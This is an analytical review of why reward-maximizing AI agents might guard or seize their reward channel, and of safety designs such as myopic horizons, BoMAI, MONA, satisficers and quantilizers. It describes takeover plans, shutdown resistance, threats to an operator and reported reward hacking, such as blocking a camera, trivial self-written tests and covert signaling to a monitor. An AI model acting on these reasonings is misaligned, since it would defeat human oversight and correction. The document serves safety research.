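Being able to switch the agent off may not be enough either. Cohen argues that any plan to seize control would have to escape notice until people were powerless to stop it, and that a good plan would keep working if someone unplugged the original agent. The agent could, for example, create a helper whose only goal was to secure the reward channel of a computer that might no longer be running. Whether such a helper would be useful to the agent depends on the agent's objective. If rewards stop counting when the computer is off,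 the helper is useful only if it prevents or reverses the shutdown.

### Long-run average reward

All these results depend on discounting. An agent could instead maximize its long-run average reward, which is the expected total over the first T steps divided by T, as T grows without limit. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen agrees that this would lead to basically the same behavior as discounting. That is true if the agent can make its channel permanently safe, but otherwise the behavior can be very different.

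If the hazard is constant and the agent gets no reward after the channel is cut, it expects only a finite number of rewards, such as 100 for a hazard of 0.01 or 10,000 for a hazard of 0.0001. Either number divided by T approaches zero as T grows. An agent that cares only about the long-run average is therefore indifferent between the two hazards, even though the safer channel is expected to last a hundred times as long.

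To get an average above zero, the agent needs some chance that its channel will last forever. A falling hazard does not guarantee this. If the hazards at successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the channel has a one in a thousand chance of surviving 999 steps and no chance of surviving forever. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is exactly one half, and the long-run average reward is 0.5.

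The first series of hazards adds up to infinity, while the second adds up to about 0.645. As long as no single hazard equals 1, the channel has a chance of lasting forever only if its hazards add up to a finite total. The long-run average equals that chance. All policies whose hazards add up to infinity therefore average zero, so they tie and rank below any policy with a finite total.

If permanent safety is possible, this agent is more extreme than a discounting one. It can never stop improving its defenses and just maintain them, because any constant hazard, however small, gives an average reward of zero. It would also give up any finite number of rewards for a slightly better chance of lasting forever, since a finite loss doesn't change the long-run average. In the earlier locked-enclosure example, a discounting agent would go without reward for at most 59 steps.

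But if some fixed risk always remains, perhaps from cosmic rays, every policy has an average reward of zero and the agent has no reason to protect its channel. The same happens if each unit of protection halves the hazard but reduces reward by 0.01 at every step. The agent would have to keep adding units to keep its total hazard finite, and 100 units would already reduce its reward to zero. Using no protection would then be as good as using six units. A discounting agent always prefers the lower hazard if protection doesn't reduce its reward, however close γ is to 1.

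## Myopic agents and agents with a limited horizon

Designers could try to remove an agent's reason to protect its reward channel by having it ignore all rewards after a certain time. The agent might count only its next reward, every reward up to a set date, or every reward within a window that moves forward as time passes. These limits have very different effects on an agent whose reward is already at its maximum.

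### Counting only the next reward

A myopic agent has γ = 0, so the value of its situation is the expected next reward. If the paper marked "1" is in front of the camera and the next reward is certain to arrive, this value is 1 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gains nothing by taping the paper down, even if the engineer will take it away a moment after the reward arrives.

All of a myopic agent's actions therefore tie, but designers can break the tie with a small penalty. Suppose that, at a point in the channel the agent can't reach, they subtract 0.001 from the reward for every movement. An agent with γ = 0.99 would accept this penalty to avoid a careless step that loses it 0.81. A myopic agent gains nothing by moving, so it keeps still.

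The tie also disappears if a cut can come before the next reward. Suppose the engineer's hand is already on the paper, and the box behind the paper shows 0.6. If the agent does nothing, the paper has a 50 per cent chance of being gone when the camera takes its next reading, so the expected reward is 0.8. If pushing the hand away lowers that chance to 1 per cent, the expected reward rises to 0.996, so even a myopic agent will push it away.

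How often this happens depends on the length of a step. If a reward arrives every second, few threats can arise before the next reward. If a reward arrives once a day and the risk of losing the paper is 1 per cent per hour, the agent has a 21 per cent chance of losing the paper before the reward arrives. An agent that chooses one course of action for the whole day then has a good reason to spend the day guarding the paper.

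A myopic agent might also seize the channel if it could do so in one step. It would put up the paper if this immediately raised its reward from 0.6 to 1, but it would not spend a step fetching the paper if another action gave even slightly more reward on that step.

The forum post *Non-myopia stories* describes a stranger reason a myopic agent might act for the future. In its example, each of a series of stamp collectors cares only about the stamps produced on its own day. Each one helps the next day's collector because it concludes that the previous day's collector must have reasoned the same way and helped it. All of them gain except the first. Some decision theories count this as rational, and a myopic agent could guard tomorrow's paper for the same reason. But the post points out that myopic training would select against such behavior, because it lowers the immediate reward. The behavior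 is also not optimal in the ordinary sense, since the agent's actions today can't change what happened yesterday.

### A fixed end date

Suppose instead that the agent counts all rewards equally up to a set step, such as the end of an episode, and ignores everything after it. There are n rewards left. The next one is certain, and a cut may come before each of the others with probability h. The second reward then arrives with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. If the agent gets nothing after a cut, adding up the n terms gives

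V = (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ)/h

With h = 0 the value is just n. The table shows how much the agent gains by lowering the hazard from 0.01 to 0.001 for the rest of the episode:

| Rewards left (n) | Value at h = 0.01 | Value at h = 0.001 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 632.3 | 532.3 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 9.56 | 9.96 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.999 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Near the end of the agent's horizon, halving the number of rewards left cuts the gain from a precaution to about a quarter, because the agent has fewer rewards to lose and fewer steps in which to lose them. It still takes any precaution that sacrifices no reward, as long as more than one reward is left. When only one is left, all its actions have the same expected reward, so it may or may not keep guarding the paper.

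The agent becomes unwilling to give up reward for protection much sooner. In the earlier example of the locked enclosure, the discounting agent would go without reward for up to 59 steps. An agent that does not discount and has 100 steps left would do so for up to 34. With 15 or fewer steps left, it would not give up reward for even one step.

An end date therefore provides more safety the closer it is. With 1,000 rewards left, this agent has more to gain from protection than the discounting agent ever does. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses models that pursue reward only for the current episode. Such a model has no incentive to support a takeover that would take longer than the episode, or to use one to seize control of the reward process, but a quicker takeover could still be worthwhile.

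The agent must also be unable to change when the episode ends. If the episode ends when the agent finishes its task, or when a supervisor notices something wrong, then the ending cuts off the agent's reward, and an agent that is still collecting reward has a reason to delay it.

### A moving window

At any given moment, an agent with a moving window values protection as much as an agent with a fixed end date and the same number of rewards ahead. Suppose the window covers ten equally weighted rewards. A careless step that raises the hazard from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the agent's expected total reward by about 0.08, and it would do the same to an agent with ten rewards left before a fixed end date. Nine steps later, the agent with the end date has nothing left to protect. The agent with the window still has ten rewards ahead of it, so carelessness would still lose it about 0.08, as it would after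 a million steps. Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer, which acts exactly like a survival agent, has a window of this kind.

So an agent with a moving window keeps protecting its reward channel for as long as it runs. It guards against any threat that it can counter in time without giving up too much reward within the window. It fails to stop only the threats that it would have to prepare for earlier than the window allows.

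Suppose a bulldozer will flatten the camera at step 30, and the agent could stop it with a wall that takes 20 steps to build, so it must start by step 10. But if the agent has a window of ten steps, then at step 10 it gives no weight to anything that happens after step 20. The bulldozer comes into the window around step 20, and a wall started then would be ready at step 40, ten steps too late.

An agent with γ = 0.99 would start building in time, even if it lost half of each reward while building. At step 10, the rewards it would give up are worth about 9, and the rewards it would save are worth about 82. The agent with the short window would also be safe if a fence that took only five steps to build could stop the bulldozer.

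*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies AI systems that might influence what people want, and so what the systems get rewarded for. It distinguishes two effects of a shorter horizon. Some kinds of influence become impossible because they take too long. Others may still be possible but no longer worthwhile, because too little time remains to benefit from them. The wall is an example of the first effect, and the enclosure that an agent won't build with 15 steps left is an example of the second. Neither effect removes every incentive, since a strip of tape that takes one step to apply is worth applying with almost any horizon.

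### Plans that change as the window moves

The preferences of the agent in the bulldozer problem change over time. At step 10, it gives no weight to the reward due at step 31. At step 25, it gives that reward as much weight as any other and would prefer to have built the wall.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which agents have this problem. They let the weight of a reward depend on two things, the step k at which the agent is deciding and the step t at which the reward arrives. Write this weight as d(k, t). Their Theorem 13 says that an agent never has reason to change its plans, in any environment, if and only if

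d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onward

where α(k) is a number that may change with k but not with t. In other words, as time passes the agent may scale the weights of all future rewards up or down together, but it may not change their proportions.

A constant γ satisfies this condition because, after ten steps, the weight of every remaining reward has been multiplied by the same factor, 1/γ¹⁰. A fixed end date also satisfies it, since rewards before the date always have a weight of 1 and rewards after it always have a weight of 0. A moving window does not satisfy it, because the weight of the reward at step 31 goes from 0 to 1 while nearer rewards keep their weight.

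In the worst case, such an agent gets nothing. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits. It is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent with a window of two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and because this repeats at every step, it never collects the reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, and one with an end date after ten steps waits until the tenth and collects 10/11.

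An agent guarding a reward already at its maximum is less likely to delay forever than the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example. That agent loses nothing by waiting, whereas each step without tape leaves the paper at risk, and part of that risk falls within the agent's horizon.

An agent that knows its priorities will change can avoid endless waiting. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game, each choosing one action and each with its own weights. They prove that there is always at least one policy that no single player would want to depart from. The waiting example has exactly two, collecting at every odd step or at every even step. The first player prefers the even steps, which lead to a reward of 2/3 rather than 1/2. However, this foresight gives the agent no direct reason to build the wall, because none of the rewards it counts at step 10 depends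 on whether there is a wall.

Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on how much an agent loses by changing its plans, which implies that cutting off a consistent discounting scheme at a great enough depth barely affects the agent's behavior. With γ = 0.99, for example, all rewards more than 1,000 steps away are together worth at most 0.004, so an agent that ignored them would protect its reward channel almost exactly as much as one that counted them.

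### BoMAI and the sealed room

A fixed end date is the most promising of these limits for a capable agent, because it allows planning within an episode but makes everything afterwards irrelevant. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a design based on this limit, called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Like AIXI, BoMAI is a theoretical learner that no real computer could run. It is "myopic" in the sense that it maximizes the total undiscounted reward of the current episode, not in the sense that it looks only one step ahead.

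BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only print text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed, and pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens. Each episode also has a time limit.

An agent in this room could take over the world only through the operator. But by the time the operator leaves and can affect the outside world, the agent has already received all the rewards it cares about. Power in the outside world is therefore of no use to it, and it has no reason to defend its reward channel against anyone there or to care whether another episode begins.

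The room has to be very well sealed for this to work. Cohen and colleagues describe a design in which the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by alternating layers of near-vacuum and concrete and a cage that blocks radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and the whole structure blows up. They consider the operator's job less hazardous than a coal miner's, and they think a large company could afford to build the room.

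BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over its actions for some episodes. Cohen and colleagues prove that it calls on the mentor less and less often and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, though they expect it to earn far more.

If the operator leaves the room early, BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. This rule makes the outside world worthless to BoMAI, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn the rule long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans about the world. But the rule also means that an early exit reduces BoMAI's total reward. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator gives a reward of 1 at each. If there is a 1 per cent chance after each reward that the operator will leave, the expected total reward is 63.4, compared with 100 if the operator were certain to stay. The agent therefore has a strong incentive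 to keep the operator in the room, perhaps by holding back the most interesting part of its answer until the end.

The designers could weaken this incentive by giving the agent some reward for the steps remaining after the operator leaves early, but that might give it an incentive to make the operator leave. If each remaining step gave a reward of 0.6, an agent receiving 0.4 per step would get more reward by making the operator leave.

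Cohen and colleagues consider a more worrying way of influencing the operator, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless it receives high rewards. BoMAI doesn't care about the outside world, so it would have no reason to prevent the damage. They think this is not extremely dangerous for two reasons. First, BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. Second, a threat of worldwide catastrophe is probably not the most believable one available. The first reason is weaker if the operator might carry out BoMAI's plan without realizing it, a possibility they mention.

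The other complication is that BoMAI might come to believe that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. The computer stores each reward in memory, and somebody could alter that memory after the episode. As with the box and the camera, the agent cannot tell from experience whether this belief is correct as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

Under the memory-cell belief, the end of the episode no longer limits the agent's horizon. The reward from today's episode can be changed at any later time, so the agent has a reason to get the operator to start a process outside that will set the cell to 1 and keep it there. *Scheming AIs* describes the same problem in trained models. If a model cares that nobody ever edits a stored reward, it has an incentive to gain and keep power indefinitely, and developers who change old rewards might accidentally teach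 it to care about this.

### Theorem 5 and the space-requirements assumption

Cohen and colleagues try to steer BoMAI away from the memory-cell belief through its starting probabilities. BoMAI chooses among models of its world, which are computer programs that predict observations and rewards. A program can use only a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, while predicting the events of an episode, but any number between episodes. Its starting probability is proportional to βˡ, where β is a number between 0 and 1, so each additional cell multiplies the probability by β. Ten additional cells make a program about a thousand times less probable if β = 0.5, and 10²⁰ times less probable if β = 0.01.

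The penalty favors programs that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. A program that tracks only the room can wait to calculate what happens outside until the episode is over, when memory is unlimited. But if its prediction of the current reward depends on what the operator will later do outside, it must calculate that first, using the limited memory available during the episode.

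Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its predicted reward does not depend on outside events that result from the agent's actions in the same episode. Their space-requirements assumption is that any sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the true world. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0 (Theorem 5).

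The proof first shows that, with probability 1, BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate. It then shows that if β is small enough, the chosen model will also, with probability close to 1, eventually use no more memory than the true model. By assumption, an accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model, so the chosen model must be benign.

The theorem is a long-run result. It doesn't give a date by which BoMAI becomes safe or a value of β that is small enough, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about what happens before then. The theorem's assumption is plausible but unproved. As preliminary evidence, they compared the size of ten standard reinforcement learning problems with the width of the smallest neural network among successful programs for each. The smallest problem, with two variables, needed a network 20 units wide, and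 the two largest, with 24 variables, needed 400 and 1,600. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is only weak evidence on whether a model with the memory-cell belief would need more memory than one without it.

### MONA

Nobody can run BoMAI, but developers can train ordinary neural networks with a short horizon. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Each action earns an immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training reinforces each action only for what it earns on that step. The agent can learn actions that help in the long run only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

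The method targets reward hacks that take several steps, where the early steps are useful only because of the later ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. Their agent still has an incentive to influence the present reward and approval, for example by misleading the person who gives the approval, as in the case of the engineer whose hand is already on the paper. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step too short for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous.

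One of their three experiments resembles the problem of a protected channel. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The developers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes into the hole. The camera can cut off further reward, and blocking it is a protective action that takes several steps and earns no reward at first.

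Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, and agents with a horizon of one step did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzed the project's released data and found that networks trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5 per cent of the time, and did what the developers wanted 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA networks never cheated and did what the developers wanted 99.9 per cent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a network that always cheated, and it learned to stop. This suggests that MONA changes what the agent has reason to do, rather than merely keeping it from discovering the trick.

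In another version, which works like the wall example, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the two boxes with four semi-transparent ones and varied whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it began to cheat. They point out that, in practice, developers will not know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

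The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and it was rewarded when the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to make the tests trivial. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA training, the model got lower measured scores but wrote programs that did better on tests it had not written.

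In the remaining experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and -1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

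The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a separate, unchanging copy of the model made from the summary. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, even though its horizon was still one step. They also prove that if approval exactly measures the future reward an action leads to, a MONA agent follows the same policy as a fully far-sighted agent. So if an overseer approved of taping the paper down because it secured later rewards, the agent would tape it down. If the approval came through the seized camera, it would always be at its maximum and could no longer guide the agent.

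Farquhar and colleagues also describe an agent that counts approval plus the rewards in a moving window of the next few steps. They warn that a longer window does not always lead to more reward or more hacking. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. For similar reasons, a short-sighted agent can carry out a long hack by accident if the first steps happen to bring high reward on their own. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks.

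These results are about how training shapes behavior, and they don't guarantee that a network trained on short horizons will have short-sighted aims. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training may not produce myopic thinking. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive to hack but does not prevent a model from hacking for other reasons.

### What a short horizon costs

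If an agent's horizon is too short to prepare for a bulldozer ten steps ahead, it is also too short for useful plans of that length. In Camera Dropbox without an approval score, agents needed a longer horizon to put even one box into the hole. Approval can make up for this, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can outperform an expert. If the approval score for each action is the reward that the expert would collect afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation.

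An agent trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves in advance would probably have given it a low score. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for present-day systems, whose hacks developers can usually find and fix.

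Approval is also hard to get right. In the Camera Dropbox results above, it was calculated from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced that solution with simple classifiers that learned to predict whether an action would lead to cheating or to the intended behavior. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did what the developers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The training runs were short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the cheating back.

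BoMAI's safety has a different drawback. Everything that earns it reward has to happen in the room, so the operator must judge a proposed cancer treatment, for example, without trying it on anyone. This gives the agent a reason to make its answers convincing, but they need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can detect errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest using later episodes to ask for the best arguments against earlier answers. They think this sort of trial and error is acceptable because a BoMAI that deceives its operator still has no goals outside the room.

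Developers may not want to accept such drawbacks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that myopic agents are more likely to give up power once they are done with it, but it also predicts demand for non-myopic agents and says that training on tasks with many successive steps will probably produce far-sighted agents by default. Where the horizon is a number in a program, a developer disappointed with the agent can easily raise it. Raising it from 10 remaining rewards to 100 lets the agent plan ten times as far ahead, but in the earlier table it also makes protecting the reward channel about 80 times as valuable.

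## Satisficing, capped and risk-averse agents

An agent can plan far ahead without wanting as much reward as possible. People often settle for a result that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Whether an agent built this way would tape down its paper and then leave everyone alone, as designers might hope, depends on how they build "good enough" into it. Different methods lead to very different behavior once the agent's reward is held at its maximum.

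### A threshold on expected value

A satisficer accepts any policy whose value reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90, γ is 0.99 and the agent gets nothing after a cut. By the earlier formula, its value is 1/(0.01 + 0.99h), so the hazard h must be at most about 0.00112. If the paper is loose and the hazard is 0.01, the value is only 50.25 and the agent has to lower the hazard. If tape lowers it to 0.001, the value rises to 90.99 and the agent has no reason to add a lock or a guard. If a clumsy new engineer then raises the hazard to 0.002, the value falls to 83.5 and the agent has to act again.

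How much protection the agent needs depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 50, it would not need the tape. With a threshold of 99, it would need a hazard of about one in 10,000. With a threshold of 100, it would need a hazard of exactly zero, so an agent that can lower its hazard but never eliminate it would always fall short. The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify what the agent does then. If it tries to get as close to the threshold as it can, it never stops adding protection, like a maximizer.

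Even a modest threshold permits extreme policies. Suppose a takeover has a 90 per cent chance of making the channel permanently safe and a 10 per cent chance of ending the reward at once. The attempt is worth 90, so it meets the threshold, as does the roll of tape. The agent's choice between them may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which it considers its options. If no other option reaches 90, it has to attempt the takeover.

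*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a forum post, describes agents that try to make an expected value equal to a target, rather than at least as high. An agent with a target of 90 would therefore also count too much protection as a failure. But a takeover with a 90 per cent chance of success meets this target exactly, so the target alone doesn't rule it out.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

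In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to modify itself can very easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer with the same utility function always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so putting one in charge gives at least as much expected utility as the satisficer's own decisions, and sometimes more. (Armstrong sets aside cases where others would punish the agent for being a maximizer.) If a good plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the satisficer can do the rewrite and leave the planning to its successor. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find very good rules to prevent this.

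Commenters on the post object that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, and that one below it could simply make the decisions a maximizer would make. Another commenter answers with a game show. Sally the satisficer wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, and her expected total would be 9, which meets it.

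The same thing can happen to a satisficer guarding its paper. In the earlier example with the suspicious engineer, being careful at every step is worth 90.99. Being careless for one step and careful ever after is worth 90.18, which still meets a threshold of 90. At the next step, if the paper has survived, the agent faces the same choice and can accept the same plan again. It may end up careless at every step, which is worth only 50.25, even though each plan it accepted was worth more than 90. A satisficer that foresees this cannot rely on its later self to follow the plan, so it has a reason to become a maximizer.

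A satisficer could also commit itself to being careful. A commenter points out that an agent that chooses a whole strategy at the start and sticks to it doesn't need to rewrite itself, and can still use its original tie-breaking rule among strategies that meet the threshold. Armstrong's argument therefore doesn't prove that every satisficer will become a maximizer. For an agent that can keep its commitments and has tape within reach, becoming a maximizer is only one of many acceptable options. This is still a poor guarantee of safety, because the threshold gives the agent no reason to avoid that option.

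Designers might add a rule that the agent's expected value must never fall below the threshold. A commenter warns that the agent could satisfy this rule by blinding itself, since its estimate cannot fall without new information. After taping down the paper, the agent could cover its other sensors and never learn about the clumsy engineer, as long as its expected value without those sensors was at least 90.

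### Capped utility

A satisficer averages its utility over possible futures and compares the average with a threshold. An agent with capped utility caps its utility in each future, then maximizes the average. In Armstrong's example, a satisficer that wants an expected nine paperclips is content once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, whereas an agent with capped utility would "obsessively count" them.

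A cap on utility does discourage long-shot gambles. A commenter imagines a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the satisficer would accept the gamble. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would much rather have nine for certain, because it values the enormous prize no more than nine paperclips.

But no level of safety is enough for this agent. Suppose its utility is the discounted reward still to come, up to a cap of 90. At γ = 0.99, it needs 230 more maximum rewards to reach the cap. With a hazard of 0.001, which is low enough for the satisficer, its chance of getting them all is about 80 per cent. Lowering the hazard to 0.0001 raises the chance to about 98 per cent. If only reaching the cap counts, the agent maximizes this probability. If smaller totals also count, a lower hazard still raises its expected utility. Because the cap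 applies to future reward, the agent needs another 230 maximum rewards at every step, however many it has already received.

A utility cap of 100 would change nothing, because the return can't exceed 100 anyway.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a reward maximizer that, like the agent in the energy argument, seizes its reward channel and then takes over all available resources, which he calls infrastructure profusion. He argues that giving an AI a goal it can finish, such as making a million paperclips, would not prevent this, because a sensible AI would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having somehow failed. It would go on making paperclips to reduce that probability, or build a huge computer to look for mistakes in its reasoning. John Danaher summarizes both arguments in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). *Superintelligence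 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the same argument about limited goals for an agent that wants only ten paperclips.

The argument applies even more directly to capped future reward. The paperclip maker is unsure about something that has probably already happened, and counting again might nearly remove that doubt. The agent with the paper has yet to receive its next 230 rewards, so it can't confirm by counting that they will arrive.

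Bostrom also considers an AI that stops once it is 95 per cent sure of success, which amounts to a satisficer's threshold. The objection is that the AI might reach 95 per cent in a way that people would not find sensible. Danaher is unsure about this objection because it is hard to know how far-fetched a possibility has to be before we can ignore it. But the takeover that meets a threshold of 90 shows that the objection holds for an exact satisficer.

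### A fixed total of reward

An agent might instead want a fixed total of reward over its lifetime, say 1,000 units, and gain nothing from any more. For this agent, unlike the others, rewards it has already received affect its choices, because they bring it closer to that total.

Suppose the agent doesn't discount, the next reward is certain, and a cut would end all reward. With 1,000 rewards left to collect, lowering the hazard from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the chance of filling the quota from 37 to 90 per cent. With ten left, it raises the chance from 99.1 to 99.9 per cent. With one left, it makes no difference. Once the quota is full, all the agent's actions tie, so it doesn't matter to the agent whether the engineer removes the paper or switches the agent off.

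Before then, the agent may have much less reason to protect its paper than to avoid being switched off. If the box will always display 0.6, an agent that loses the paper at the start needs 1,667 steps to fill the quota instead of 1,000. The delay doesn't matter to an agent that doesn't discount and is sure to keep running. But if the agent faces a shutdown risk of 0.0001 per step, the extra steps lower its chance of filling the quota from 90 to 85 per cent, which gives it some reason to protect the paper.

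The agent is sure to stop only if it has no doubt about its count. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 rewards but thinks each record has a one in 1,000 chance of being false. The probability that all of them are genuine is only 37 per cent, so it keeps going. Ten spare rewards would reduce the probability of a shortfall to about one in 100 million, but not to zero. If collecting and protecting more spare rewards has no drawbacks, an exactly optimal agent will continue. This is Bostrom's argument again, though the doubt is now so small that almost any penalty for continuing would stop the agent.

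Designers could avoid the doubt by defining the quota as a number in the agent's memory. The agent might then write "1,000" there. It would have nothing left to protect if its goal is for the number to reach 1,000 once, but if the number has to stay at 1,000, the agent has to guard the memory cell instead of the paper. A quota that resets every week also gives the agent a permanent reason to protect its channel, since it will always need rewards for future weeks.

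### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the quantilizer, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor meant to make extreme policies unlikely without listing them. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option before the agent tries to do well. These probabilities could be estimates of how likely a person would be to choose each option. The quantilizer then ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

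Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who might look after the paper would leave it loose, 39 per cent would tape it down, and just under 1 per cent would lock it in a room. One in a million would take over the world, which would make the paper perfectly safe. A maximizer always chooses the takeover. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the best tenth of this distribution, which consists of the takeover, the locked room and some of the taping. It tapes the paper down about 90 per cent of the time, locks it away about 10 per cent of the time, and takes over the world once in 100,000 times.

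The last figure follows from the way the agent samples. Suppose a policy has probability p in the base distribution. If it falls outside the top fraction q, its new probability is 0. If it falls inside, the agent divides p by q, so that the probabilities it has kept add up to 1. If it falls on the boundary, the agent keeps only part of p before dividing. The policy's new probability therefore can't exceed p/q. With q = 0.1, no policy becomes more than ten times as likely as it was.

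The same limit applies to expected harm. However much hidden harm each policy does, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, provided no policy's harm is negative. A method that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution would break this guarantee if all the hidden harm came from that action. Among methods that respect the limit, a quantilizer has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows. Ryan Carey goes over Taylor's proofs in *When to use quantilization* (2019).

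A quantilizer also avoids Armstrong's problem, at least if its base distribution is suitable. Becoming a maximizer may be an excellent way to reach a threshold, but MIRI points out that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people hardly ever hand their decisions over to a maximizer, a quantilizer based on their behavior will hardly ever do so either. Ties are also less worrying for a quantilizer than for a maximizer, which could do anything if every policy left the paper equally safe. In the same situation, a quantilizer that chooses among tied options in proportion to their base probabilities would imitate the people whose behavior it is based on.

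The quantilizer still favors protection. In the example, it never leaves the paper loose, and it is ten times as likely to take over the world as one of the people. A one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe may be too high, particularly if the agent chooses again every day, since the total risk over ten years would be about 3.6 per cent. If the base distribution described how soldiers guard a treasure, violence might not be unusual.

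Quantilizing each small action separately can be much worse than quantilizing the whole sequence at once. Suppose a takeover requires six moves, and a person would make each one with probability 0.1, giving the sequence a base probability of one in a million. If each move ranked highest at its step, a quantilizer that samples moves one at a time with q = 0.1 would make every move with certainty and always take over. In general, sampling this way can multiply the probability of an n-move sequence by up to 1/qⁿ, rather than 1/q. MIRI accepts that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and guarding a pinned reward involves a very long series of decisions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions with discounted rewards. It gives an efficient way to compute the policy and finds that quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimizing.

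Carey also notes that the guarantee's usefulness depends on the assumption that hidden effects can only be bad. If ordinary actions could have enormous hidden benefits as well as harms, the quantilizer might lose the benefits while making the harms more likely, and only exact imitation would be safe. Building a quantilizer is also difficult. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought calls training one an open problem.

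### Agents that dislike risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. The aim is to make a risky rebellion unattractive to an AI whose goals turn out to be bad, so that people could buy its cooperation with a modest payment.

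The preferred form is constant absolute risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

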